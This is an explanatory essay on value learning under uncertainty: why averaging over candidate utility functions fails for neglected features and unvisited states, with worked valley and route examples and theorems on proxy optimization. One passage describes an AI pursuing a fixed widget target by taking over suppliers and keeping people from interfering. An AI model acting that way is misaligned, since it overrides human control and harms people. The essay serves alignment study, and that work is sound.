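# What a distribution over utility functions leaves out: features no hypothesis values and situations no evidence covers

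## How a system averages over candidate utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A machine with such a function can predict where each action leads and choose the action whose outcome scores highest. The hard part is writing the function down, because people care about many things and struggle to state the trade-offs they easily make every day.

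Many researchers therefore give the machine a set of candidate functions instead of one. The machine assigns a probability to each candidate, revises the probabilities as it observes what people choose, and acts to get the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. Inferring a utility function from people's behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a known score to behaviour. Averaging is appealing because a mistaken guess about people's values does less harm at a weight of 20% than at 100%. But it does not solve the problem if people care about something that none of the candidates scores, or if the machine reaches situations unlike any that the evidence came from.

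### Learning weights from choices

In route planning, for example, Google cannot ask each traveller how many minutes a smooth road is worth, so it infers such preferences from the routes people take, as Matt Barnes explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (2023). A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, here the road segment the traveller is on. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a state, such as the minutes a segment takes or whether it is paved. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature, then a *linear reward* scores the state as w·φ(s), the sum of each feature value multiplied by its weight. The score of a whole route is the sum over its segments.

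*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the technical paper behind the system, describes rewards fitted to 110 million recorded trips. The features include predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type. The paper compares several models, the simplest of which is a linear reward. The best worldwide model, which is larger, reproduced the driver's exact route in 49.6% of cases, compared with 42.8% for travel time with hand-tuned penalties.

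Google's system settles on one reward function for each region. A Bayesian system keeps several, called *value hypotheses*. Suppose a planner has two hypotheses about a certain driver. Both subtract one point per minute of travel, but the first also subtracts one point per kilometre of unpaved road, and the second subtracts six. The planner starts with even odds, then observes the driver choose a fully paved 30-minute route over a 23-minute route with 2 km of unpaved road. The chosen route scores −30 under both hypotheses. The other route scores −25 under the first, which makes the driver's choice a mistake, and −35 under the second, which makes it right.

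People do make mistakes, so the usual model of choice makes the better option likelier without making it certain: the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × score), where β sets how reliably people pick what they prefer. With β at about 0.28, a five-point advantage gives the better route an 80% chance. The driver's choice therefore had a probability of 20% under the first hypothesis and 80% under the second, and Bayes' rule,

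p(w | choice) ∝ p(choice | w) × p(w),

moves the planner from even odds to 20% and 80%. These revised probabilities are the *value posterior*. Robots that learn from a person's choice between two movements use the same rule, for instance in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025).

### The average is itself a single function

Write pᵢ for the probability of hypothesis i and wᵢ for its weights. The expected score of a state is then

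E[w·φ(s)] = Σᵢ pᵢ (wᵢ·φ(s))

= (Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ)·φ(s) = E[w]·φ(s).

The system gets the same number whether it scores the state under every hypothesis and averages the scores, or averages the hypotheses' weights first and scores the state once. In the example, the average penalty is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 points per unpaved kilometre. Suppose a new trip offers a 20-minute route with 3 km unpaved and a 32-minute paved route. The unpaved route scores −38 under the six-point penalty and −23 under the one-point penalty, for a weighted average of −35. A planner certain that the penalty is five points also gets −35, so both planners take the paved route, which scores −32.

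The result extends to long sequences of actions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the best policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) under a distribution of rewards is the optimal policy for the mean reward. Their proof uses the same linearity. A policy determines how often the system can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted, and its value is the sum over states of these visit counts times the rewards. Averaging that value over the distribution therefore just replaces each reward with its mean. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the equivalent statement that this policy minimizes expected regret, the average shortfall from the best policy under each hypothesis.

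The collapse does not depend on linear rewards either. If the hypotheses are arbitrary functions Uᵢ, their average Σᵢ pᵢUᵢ(s) is still one function of the state, the *posterior mean*, even if no single list of weights describes it. The hypotheses do need a common scale, because doubling every weight in a hypothesis doubles its influence on the average without changing how it ranks routes. This is one reason authors limit the size of w. In the driver's case, the common scale comes from the point per minute.

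Averaging loses the disagreement between hypotheses. A paved route of 35 minutes scores −35 under both hypotheses, while the unpaved route's two scores lie 15 points apart, yet the planner is indifferent between the routes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that planning for the highest expected reward would have discarded the uncertainty about the reward that had been computed for its robot. The robot in the paper plans for unfavourable hypotheses instead.

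The equivalence holds only for a system whose beliefs stay fixed while it acts. If the planner could find out which hypothesis was right before choosing between the 32-minute paved route and the unpaved one, its expected utility would be −30.2 instead of −32 (the paved route 80% of the time at −32, the unpaved route 20% of the time at −23). An answer from the driver is therefore worth up to 1.8 points. For a planner certain of the five-point penalty, the expected gain from asking would be zero.

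### Why should a mixture be safer than its parts?

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski asks why a weighted average of several roughly right utility functions should be safe to optimize if none of them is safe to optimize alone. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For machines, the danger lies in optimizing a *proxy*, any function that stands in for *true utility*, the function that would score states as the people concerned would. A roughly right proxy can go badly wrong when a strong optimizer looks for the state that scores highest on it, and a weighted average of roughly right functions is itself a roughly right proxy.

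Demski considers two answers. The first is that the average might be closer to true utility than a typical member of the mixture is. He grants this but calls it a difference of degree, since the average would withstand somewhat more optimization and then fail in the same way. The second is that averaging encourages the system to hedge, because a disaster under one hypothesis lowers the average. This incentive is weak. If the true utility function has a probability of 40%, and a plan loses ten points under it but gains seven under every other candidate, the plan changes the average by 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 7 = +0.2, so the system adopts it. Demski concludes that, as a first approximation, the true function needs more than half the probability to guarantee that the system takes it into account at all. He regards this as the worst case, because hypotheses that fit the same evidence should overlap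 a good deal.

Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal for handling Goodhart's law the essay criticizes, replied that the worst case assumes that true utility is roughly linear in resources. If true utility drops steeply when some key variable runs out, the plan loses a thousand points instead of ten, and even a 40% weight is more than enough to stop it. This seems right, but only if some hypothesis includes that variable.

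Another commenter argued that an uncertain system would ask people before doing anything drastic. Demski answered that asking questions has diminishing returns. At some point the available evidence may not distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, and the system then puts its full effort into optimizing the mixture of them.

Another defence of averaging is that maximizing the expected score is the best anyone can do under uncertainty. Demski accepts this if the true utility function really was drawn from the distribution, or if the distribution captures a person's uncertainty exactly. He doubts that any distribution inside a working machine meets either condition, because the world is far more complicated than a model that has to fit inside a small part of it.

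### A missing input and a missing observation

Demski's question concerns mixtures in general. Two particular defects can make a mixture wrong, and they call for different treatment.

A *neglected feature* affects true utility, but every value hypothesis gives equal scores to any two states that differ only in that feature. The average then gives them equal scores too, whatever the probabilities. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot that carries cups. Its user wants the cups kept close to the table and pushes the arm down, but none of the robot's hypotheses includes the distance to the table. A Bayesian update treats the push as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, so it shifts probability among hypotheses that are all wrong, and the average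 still ignores the distance to the table.

Road travel offers a milder case. The Google Maps paper lists hills, safety and scenery among the things that travellers trade off, but not among the features it names. A linear reward on the named features alone would give a coastal road and a road past a landfill the same score if they matched in time, distance and surface. The paper's largest model also has an adjustable reward for every road segment, which could account for the appeal of a fine view on roads that people already drive, but not on a road that opened last week.

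That last limitation belongs to the other defect, which concerns where the observations come from. The *visited region* is the set of states on which the evidence about values bears. In one of Barnes's examples, Google had marked a road in Nottingham as private property because of a gate, so Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, so drivers kept using the road, and their trips allowed the learned reward to correct the mistake and favour the road. A fitted hypothesis still produces scores outside the visited region, but these are *extrapolation*, meaning that they come from the prior probabilities and the mathematical form of the hypothesis.

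Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a small grid of terrain. A designer writes a reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot treats that reward as evidence of what she wants. The test maps are 5% lava. In the basic version, the robot has a feature for lava, and its hypotheses give that feature many different weights. But the feature equals zero everywhere in training, so every lava weight leads to the same behaviour there and the evidence cannot favour one over another. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the probabilities for the lava weight don't change. If the prior also treats positive and negative weights alike, the mean lava weight is zero, and a robot that maximizes the average reward crosses lava as if it were harmless.

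A neglected feature also has a mean weight of zero, so an expected-utility maximizer can't distinguish the two defects. A planner that looked at the spread of scores could detect the problem with lava, because the scores for lava vary widely across hypotheses. It would find no such variation for the distance to the table, because no hypothesis includes that feature.

A posterior can be wide without either gap being present. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that carries a mug of coffee after lessons in which the teacher paid little attention to how near the mug came to people. Distance to people is among the robot's candidate features and varies across the movements it can show, so the robot lacks only a good estimate of the weight. Well-chosen questions provide that estimate, and in simulation the paper's method beat standard question selection by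 up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The method needs the list of candidate features in advance. It also uses a language model to judge which features are irrelevant to the task, and pulls their weights towards zero. If the language model wrongly judged a feature irrelevant, the robot would come close to neglecting that feature despite measuring it.

The route planner can meet all four combinations.

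| | Does any hypothesis depend on it? | Does the evidence bear on it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain weight only | Yes | Yes | Short unpaved stretches, common in the recorded trips, with a penalty of either one or six points per kilometre |
| Neglected feature | No | Yes | Scenery, which drivers in the data pass every day and for which the reward has no input |
| Unvisited region | Yes | No | An unpaved road of 80 km, when no recorded trip had more than 3 km |
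| Both gaps | No | No | A flooded road, with no input for water depth and no trips from a flood |

The 80 km road shows that a region can be unvisited even when all its features are familiar. Both hypotheses extend their penalty linearly, to 80 points under one and 480 under the other, and neither includes the chance that an ordinary car breaks down halfway. A few long trips would help, but more trips of the usual kind would not. No number of trips would help with scenery until someone adds it as an input.

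*Realizability* is the assumption that the true utility function is among the hypotheses. A neglected feature violates it by definition, and researchers disagree about whether designers can ever rely on it. The assumption can fail even when every relevant input is present. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if their robot received terrain as red, green and blue colour values, probably no linear reward on those three numbers would represent the designer's wishes well. Realizability can also give little protection when it holds. In the basic lava test, the correct weight is among the hypotheses from the start, but nothing on the training map can raise its probability above that of the others.

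## Features that no hypothesis values

No way of combining the cup-carrying robot's hypotheses could have made up for the missing distance to the table. Two premises are enough to show this for any system of the kind:

1. Every value hypothesis scores a state from the same limited list of features.
2. The system chooses between states only by the scores that the hypotheses give them.

The hypotheses U₁, …, Uₙ score a state s using only its listed features, φ(s). If two states s and t differ only in a neglected feature, then φ(s) = φ(t), so Uᵢ(s) = Uᵢ(t) for every i. A system that uses only these scores has to treat the two states alike.

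How the system combines the scores makes no difference. Identical lists have the same mean, the same lowest entry and the same tenth percentile, so a planner that guards against its least favourable hypotheses still cannot distinguish s from t. If each hypothesis counts as a voter, s and t tie in every voter's ranking. A bargaining rule that multiplies the scores gets the same product for both.

Some of these rules protect hypotheses from one another. In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski mentions multiplying the hypotheses' utilities together, each raised to the power of its hypothesis's probability, because a system that maximized this product would never drive the utility under one hypothesis to zero to raise it under the others. Another participant brings up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which delegates for rival moral views bargain over what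 to do. But if no delegate values a feature, bargaining protects it no better than averaging does.

A tie means that the system will give up nothing to preserve the neglected feature and will accept any loss of it for the smallest gain in a feature that counts. Breaking ties in favour of leaving things as they are would help only when the ties are exact. The system also has no reason to ask about the feature, since by its own calculation no answer could change a score. To avoid these problems, a rule must use something besides the scores, such as how much a plan changes the world from its starting state.

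### A valley with three features

Suppose a system manages a river valley where people care about crop yield (a), housing (b) and the quality of the river (c). Each feature is a number no lower than −10, and all three draw on the same resources:

2^a + 2^b + 2^c ≤ 24.

Each extra point of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the point before it. (Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a budget of this form for two features, happiness and beauty.) Let true utility be a + b + c. The best state within the budget is (3, 3, 3), which uses 8 units on each feature and has a value of 9.

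The system has two hypotheses, 3a + b and a + b, each with a probability of 50%. Neither includes the river. Their mean is 2a + b. Under this budget, a weighted sum is largest when spending on each feature is proportional to its weight, because one more unit then adds the same amount to the sum whichever feature receives it. With weights of 2, 1 and 0, crops get about 16 units and housing about 8. The river gets the minimum, about 0.001 units, which puts it at its floor of −10. The outcome is almost exactly (4, 3, −10).

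Compared with (3, 3, 3), the score rises from 12 to 15 under one hypothesis and from 6 to 7 under the other, while true utility falls from 9 to about −3. The system has traded 13 points of river quality for one point of crop yield, and the result counts as an improvement under both of its hypotheses.

Other rules for combining the two scores give nearly the same result.

| What the system maximizes | a | b | c | Score under 3a + b | Score under a + b | True utility |
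|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility, for comparison | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Mean of the two scores | 4.00 | 3.00 | −10 | 15.0 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| Lower of the two scores | 3.58 | 3.58 | −10 | 14.3 | 7.2 | −2.8 |
| Higher of the two scores | 4.17 | 2.58 | −10 | 15.1 | 6.8 | −3.2 |
| Product of the two scores | 3.90 | 3.18 | −10 | 14.9 | 7.1 | −2.9 |

With only two hypotheses, the lower and the higher score are the only quantiles. Each of the last four states beats (3, 3, 3) under both hypotheses, so each would win a vote against it even if the vote had to be unanimous. The rules differ in how they divide the budget between crops and housing, which is the only point on which the hypotheses differ.

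Maximizing the lower score, the cautious choice here, recovers 0.2 of the 12 points that the valley lost. Neth makes the same point more generally, arguing that doing well on several proxies at once can help, but the whole set may miss a feature that nobody can measure.

The tie harms the river only because the budget is shared. A theorem that Neth reproduces shows that strong optimization causes this kind of harm whenever features compete for limited resources.

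### Three reasons for a mean weight of zero

A mean weight of zero on the river can have three different causes. A system that maximizes the mean acts the same way whichever one applies, but each needs a different fix.

The system's representation may leave out the river. If nobody has installed a gauge and the data have no column for water quality, the system has no way to record the river's death. Someone has to add an input for water quality before any hypothesis can use it.

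The system may instead measure the river, but every hypothesis gives the readings a weight of zero. The cup-carrying robot is probably closer to this case, since a robot arm's controller tracks the position of its hand. More evidence does not help, because any hypothesis that values the river starts with a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise it. This case is easier to fix, though, because a designer only has to add hypotheses, and an auditor who reads the logs can see c falling.

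Finally, the hypotheses may give a feature opposite weights that cancel in the mean. Suppose the evidence doesn't show whether people want the river full or want its water on the fields, so the two hypotheses are 2a + b + c and 2a + b − c, at even odds. The mean is again 2a + b, and maximizing it leads to (4, 3, −10). But the two hypotheses score that outcome 1 and 21, compared with 12 and 6 at (3, 3, 3), so a planner that checks how far its hypotheses disagree has a clear warning. If it maximizes the lower score instead of the mean, it keeps the river at 0, and true utility is about 6.9. The lava robot with independent weights was in this position.

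With the original pair, 3a + b and a + b, the gap between the scores also grows as the river dies, from 6 to 8. That growth comes entirely from the disagreement about crops. It would be the same if the river had stayed at 3, so it gives no information about c.

So cancelling weights are the only one of the three causes that shows up in the posterior. The other two may still show up in how well the hypotheses fit the evidence. The driver's choice of the paved route had a probability of 80% under one hypothesis and 20% under the other, which moved the route planner from even odds to 80% and 20%. Probabilities of 0.8% and 0.2% would have led to the same posterior, even though the choice would then have been very unlikely under both hypotheses. The posterior doesn't show this poor fit because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

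Bobu and colleagues keep that information by estimating how well a person's input fits each hypothesis in absolute terms. When people taught their robot about a feature outside its hypotheses, it usually had low confidence in all of them, except when the missing feature was correlated with one it had. For example, one group of demonstrations was meant to keep the arm away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, and the robot inferred that it should keep away from the laptop. That behavior would protect the person only while the laptop was close by.

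The robot in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) learns less from a correction that its hypotheses explain badly. This prevents some wrong inferences but doesn't supply the missing feature, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), when the robot's confidence drops below a threshold, it asks the person to teach it a new feature. She does this by guiding the arm, starting from a state where the feature is strongly present. The robot builds the feature out of 27 position coordinates for its joints and the objects around it, along with the orientation of its hand. It can learn distance to the table from these inputs, but not the temperature of the coffee, which they don't include. The method can therefore add a missing feature only if the robot's inputs already capture it and a person happens to act on it where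 the robot can observe.

### One hypothesis that includes the river

The picture changes a great deal once any hypothesis includes the river. Add a third hypothesis to the valley, a + b + c, with probability p, and let the original two share the rest equally. The mean becomes

(2 − p)a + b + pc.

The weights add up to 3 whatever p is, so the river's share of the budget is 8p units, and c = 3 + log₂ p until it reaches the floor. With p at 10%, the river settles at about −0.3 and true utility is 6.6, up from −3. At 1%, true utility is 3.3, and at 0.1% it is about zero. Each tenfold cut in p lowers the river by 3.3 points. The river reaches −10 only when p is 1 in 8,192 or less.

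A planner that maximizes the lowest score ignores p. It chooses about (3.5, 3.5, 0), with a true utility of 7.0, as long as the third hypothesis is on its list. It stops at a river quality of zero because above that point a + b is again the lowest score. The position of zero on the river-quality scale is a convention, however, and if the designer had put it elsewhere, the planner would have chosen a different river quality.

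The added hypothesis does not have to be right. If a hypothesis that values only the river replaces a + b + c, again at 10%, true utility comes to 6.7. A participant in the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* says more generally that people's actual preferences need not be among the hypotheses, as long as every plan those preferences would veto is also vetoed by at least one hypothesis. This condition is weaker than realizability, but it still requires some hypothesis to include the river.

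These numbers are encouraging partly because the budget constraint is curved. As the river gets worse, improving it by one point takes less of the budget, so eventually even a small weight justifies the improvement. Without that curvature, a small weight may have no effect, because a hypothesis's probability determines how the system trades one good against another, not what share of the resources each gets. In Demski's example, a system that gives even odds to wanting paperclips and wanting staples has no particular reason to make both. It might look for an object that serves as either, but if that object takes more material than a plain paperclip or staple, the system fills the universe with whichever of the two is more efficient to make.

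Armstrong's 2018 essay *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* works through a case with many more variables. People care about 5 known variables and about 100 of a further 1,000, and the agent does not know which 100. Every variable starts at zero. The agent has 1,000 units to spend, and x units raise a variable to √x. If it counts only the 5 known variables, it raises each to about 14 and spends nothing on the rest.

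Armstrong then has the agent maximize the expected mean of all 105 variables that matter. An unknown variable has one chance in ten of being among them, so it gets a tenth of a known variable's weight. If all variables draw on the budget in the same way, the agent sets each known one to about 8.2 and each unknown one to about 0.82. Although each unknown variable gets little, the thousand of them together take up two-thirds of the budget.

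In the essay, some of the unknown variables are "stiff": they need 40 times the investment to reach the same value. An agent that maximizes the mean leaves these barely above zero. Armstrong finds this unsatisfactory because losing one important thing may spoil all the others. He therefore sets the utility function equal to the lowest of the 105 variables that matter. This is a minimum over variables within the function, and the agent still averages over what it doesn't know. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that none of them matters is about 1.5%, so the agent in effect looks after all 1,005 variables.

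Neither version does anything for variable number 1,006.

### Can the list be long enough?

If even a little weight on a feature has a large effect, the obvious plan is to include every feature. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) provides part of the case for doing so. It simulates a person who knows her own preferences but occasionally makes mistakes when she gives a robot orders. The robot can follow an order or act on its own estimate of her preferences.

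In a simulation by Milli and colleagues, a robot that tracked irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones did better than a robot that always obeyed, and in the long run the extra features did not hurt its performance. A robot that lacked relevant features overrode the person more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that too many features are far better than too few. The features varied independently, so no feature the robot tracked could serve as a proxy for a missing one. This makes missing features look somewhat worse than they would be if features were correlated. But the robot's actions had no lasting effects on the world, so the simulation leaves out the harm a robot could do by depleting a neglected feature over time.

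The paper also offers a test for missing features. A robot that picks the weights under which an order is most likely should nearly always agree with the first order it gets, since some set of weights will usually make that order the best one. If the robot often disagrees during a trial period, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it goes back to obeying. In the simulation, which used a trial of ten orders, this test helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

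Merker and colleagues mention three sources for the list of features: engineers can write it by hand, a system can learn it from data, or a language model can extract it from a description of the task. Each source misses different features, and every hypothesis built on the list leaves out whatever its source missed.

Armstrong answers this in his reply to *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* He proposes building the class of hypotheses by a process and defining the right utility function as whatever that process produces. He agrees with Demski that the argument for averaging needs realizability, but a function defined this way is automatically in the class. For this to work, the designers have to make the class large enough to be confident they missed nothing, and settle in advance the assumptions that connect what people do to what they value. Armstrong adds that nobody has to foresee every future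 problem, as long as the function would count each one as a problem if it came up.

Demski grants that this justifies a kind of realizability. He still expects methods that don't assume realizability to produce a more robust design, partly because a working system may have to do without such a large class, and partly because people don't exactly have a utility function. He calls this an intuition and says he may not have fully absorbed Armstrong's point. His concern, as he explains in his essay, is that when no hypothesis is right, beliefs may not settle as evidence accumulates and can keep swinging between wrong answers.

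One method he has in mind is calibration, which means correcting scores by their track record. If plans with scores above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated system lowers such scores, even if the reason for the error is unknown. In the valley, this could account for the damage to the river without any hypothesis about rivers. But calibration requires someone to report how good past outcomes actually were, and there is little data for correcting scores that have rarely occurred.

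Demski seems to have the stronger argument on realizability, at least for neglected features. Defining the right function as the output of a process ensures that the process will find it, but not that the function will include the river. If the process starts from choices that people made about crops and housing, it can return a function of a and b alone, and that function will be right by definition even while the people downstream object. Armstrong's point about future problems is the stronger part of his reply, since the people of the valley may never have thought about the river until it began to smell. But the system then needs to receive their complaint and connect it to something it can represent while the river can still recover.

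Another participant in the same discussion would have the system look for missing hypotheses itself. In the participant's example, the owner of an alien pet has an unusual idea that every hypothesis so far predicts the pet will love. A careful owner would first try to think of a new hypothesis that fits everything observed to date but predicts that the idea will kill the pet. Demski replied that he was thinking of cases where such hypotheses are already present but are outweighed by the others. With a neglected feature, the difficulty comes earlier, in forming the hypothesis at all. The owner can imagine the pet suffocating because she knows about air, but a system with no representation of river quality cannot form a hypothesis that includes harm to it, however cautious the system is.

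Armstrong has not claimed that the list can be complete. At the end of his 2018 essay, he notes that the agent in the example was given its 1,000 variables, and asks what would happen if it had not been. He suggests processes that examine human minds to estimate which variables matter and where to look for new ones, though he says this may be a challenge. He also asks about a variable that people might want either high or low, which is again the case of cancelling weights. In a later passage, quoted in Demski's essay, he considers the possibility that some human uncertainty about values cannot fit into an AI's model because it concerns something that nobody can yet imagine. He cannot rule this out, and thinks it far likelier than a world that is hellish in a way no one could describe, which he had argued is impossible.

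## Why neglected features are pushed to extremes

The valley's river suffered because it shared a budget with the crops, even though a system that places no value on the river has no reason of its own to ruin it. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) made the general point that if an objective depends on only k of n variables, a system that optimizes it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the outcome may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

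Russell says this happens "often", but doesn't specify when it happens or which extreme the variables go to. A mathematical model published a few years later specifies both, at least for worlds that fit its assumptions.

### A trade that always pays

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a state of the world as a list of L features. True utility is continuous and *strictly increasing* in each feature, which means that raising any one feature while the others stay the same makes the state better. A state is feasible only if its cost, which is also continuous and strictly increasing in each feature, stays within a budget. Each feature has a lower bound, or floor.

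A robot receives a proxy that depends on fewer than L features and is continuous and strictly increasing in them. It then changes the world step by step, moving only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model does not specify how the robot chooses its steps, so the results hold for any route it might take.

Theorem 1 says that if this process settles on a final state, every neglected feature is at its floor there. The proof supposes the opposite and finds a contradiction:

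1. Suppose some neglected feature is still above its floor in the final state.
2. Lower it slightly. The proxy doesn't change, because it does not depend on that feature, but the cost falls.
3. Spend the saving on a feature that the proxy does depend on. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score.
4. The earlier state therefore did not have the highest score, so the process could not have ended there.

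In the valley, the system can start from (3, 3, 3) and let the river fall by one point. This frees 4 of the river's 8 units, which raise crop yield from 3 to about 3.6. Much later, when crops already have 16 units, letting the river fall from −9 to −10 frees about 0.001 units, which raise crop yield by 0.00009. People would never agree to such a trade, but the system makes it because its score rises slightly.

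Indifference to the river removes any resistance to changing it. The cost function determines the direction of the change, because it assigns a lower cost to a worse river than to a better one.

### The posterior mean as a proxy

Theorem 1 is about a single proxy, and the posterior mean counts as one. If every hypothesis is continuous and strictly increasing in the same incomplete list of features, the mean is too, so the theorem applies to it whatever the probabilities are. It also applies to the lowest score across hypotheses, because raising a feature that raises every score also raises the lowest one. This is why the cautious planner in the valley left the river at −10 too.

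The system will usually be unsure about outcomes too. Neth points out that the model can handle this if each number in the list is a feature's expected value. Theorem 1 then implies that a neglected feature's expected value goes to its floor. This assumes that people care only about expected values, but they may also care about how features vary together, for example whether the harvest and the river fail in the same year.

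Mean utility may not be strictly increasing in every feature, but that alone does not protect the river, because the proof needs only one feature that always raises the mean. If the hypotheses disagreed about housing and mean utility fell as housing increased, the system could still turn the river into crops. The pressure on the river stops only when the system can fully satisfy its objective with resources to spare.

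Suppose both hypotheses in the valley count crops and housing only up to a level of 3. The system then spends 8 units on each, and the remaining 8 can't add any utility under either hypothesis. The river may or may not stay at 3, but the system gains nothing by lowering it to get more crops or housing.

Averaging makes it harder to reach the point where the system has nothing more to gain. If one hypothesis counts crops up to 3 and the other up to 5, the mean keeps rising until crops reach 5, which would take 32 units. The system has 24, so it keeps housing at 3, gives everything else to crops and ends at (4, 3, −10), as before. With caps like these, the highest cap determines when more of a feature stops raising the mean.

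Hypotheses that penalize both too much and too little behave differently. If one puts the ideal crop yield at 2, another puts it at 4, and both subtract the squared distance from the ideal, their average is highest at 3. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, starts from Russell's remark and examines whether such targets are safe. In its example, an AI can make 10 widgets the conventional way, 15 efficiently, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. An AI whose goal is exactly 15 widgets seems to have little use for the last two plans.

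But the real world has random shocks. If the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, the expected score is

−variance(v) − (mean(v) − 15)².

A sensible production plan handles the second term. The first term improves whenever output becomes more predictable, so the AI has a reason to build spare capacity, take over its suppliers and keep people from interfering. The post concludes that the objective still pushes the variance to an unusual value. In the valley, a system with a target crop yield would have a reason to dam the river against dry years.

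This seems right, but the incentive is limited in a way that the incentive to maximize is not. A plan that averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2 scores −4, so perfect control of the world could add only 4 points. How much damage those 4 points justify depends on what else the objective includes, and it does not include a neglected feature.

### How far true utility can fall

Theorem 1 does not imply that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it may even be the best one available. Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it must be bad.

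The theorem relies on *compactness*. For sets of states like these, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its own boundary. For every level of utility u, the states that are worth at least u and fit the budget must form a compact set, ignoring the floors. Moving far enough in any one direction must therefore either break the budget or bring utility below u. The valley satisfies this condition. No feature can exceed about 4.6, because that takes the whole budget, so in any state worth at least u no feature can be lower than about u − 9.2.

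When compactness holds, by Theorem 2, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually bring true utility down to any given level u or below, as long as the floor of some neglected feature is low enough for that u. In the valley, suppose u is −50. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among those with true utility of at least −50. From that state, the system can raise the score by lowering the river a little more and using the saving for crops. The highest-scoring states therefore have true utility below −50, and a thorough optimizer ends up in one of them. This requires the river's floor to be below about −57. With a floor of −10, true utility cannot fall to −50.

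The condition is also necessary for this guarantee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how to build an incomplete proxy whenever compactness fails at some level of true utility, along with a path on which the proxy goes as high as possible while true utility keeps returning to that level.

They explain the mechanism with *sensitivity*, the extra utility from a small increase in a feature divided by the extra resources the increase requires. It measures how much good the next unit of resources would do if it went to that feature. Sensitivity usually falls as a feature grows, either because people value further increases less or because further increases require more resources. Optimizing a proxy can therefore do good at first, when it moves resources to features that were short of them, but it does harm once the neglected features have become the better use of those resources. In the valley's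 final state, a small amount of resources would do about 16,000 times as much good for the river as for crops, but the system's objective does not reflect this difference.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends content. It has four features:

- advertising revenue
- the quality of users' engagement
- the diversity of the content
- the well-being of the community

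True utility is the sum of the four features. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the example caps the sum of the squared features at 100. The service starts with high diversity and well-being, as it might with a chronological feed. The proxy contains revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being.

In their simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. This happens whichever two features the proxy includes. For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two features at 7, so that the squares add up to 100 and true utility is 16. As the service shifts attention to revenue and engagement, true utility climbs to 20, when all four features equal 5. If the proxy is the plain sum of its two features, the shift continues until those two reach about 7.1 and the others fall to zero, which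 leaves true utility at 14.1.

The constraint in this example does not quite fit the model, which requires a strictly increasing cost function. A square also grows as a number falls further below zero, so lowering diversity from 0 to −3 would use up 9 units of the budget instead of freeing any. Even with a floor of −10, the optimizer would therefore leave diversity and well-being at zero, and Theorem 1 would give the wrong answer.

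With floors at zero, the example meets the model's assumptions and Theorem 1 holds. But Theorem 2 covers what happens as the floors get lower, and there the constraint stops working as intended. The best possible utility is 20 and the process ends at 14.1, so the service can lose at most 5.9 points. The example is therefore good evidence for the rise and fall, but not for unlimited harm. A budget like the valley's, where cost keeps falling as a feature gets worse, does produce unlimited harm.

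### The floor and the starting point

Neth has two objections to explaining proxy failure by compactness. The first is that requiring compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than some value, then every state that fits the budget is worth at least that value. Without the floors, those states extend downwards without end, so they cannot form a compact set.

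Neth uses his own example to show that compactness is not what makes a proxy harmful. He passes the true utility, happiness plus beauty, through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Compactness no longer holds, but the new function ranks all states in the same order, so the best state is the same, and optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness still drives the world to the same corner. This does not count against the proof, because a theorem that guarantees unlimited losses has to exclude functions under which losses are limited.

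Neth also objects that the theorem does not establish whether anyone ends up worse off, because that depends on how low each feature can fall. In his example, happiness and beauty can't fall below zero, and maximizing happiness alone ends with a true utility of about 4.25. This is a loss for a world that starts with 3 points of each and a small gain for one that starts with 2 of each.

He proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

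- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one neglected feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some neglected feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than today's state.

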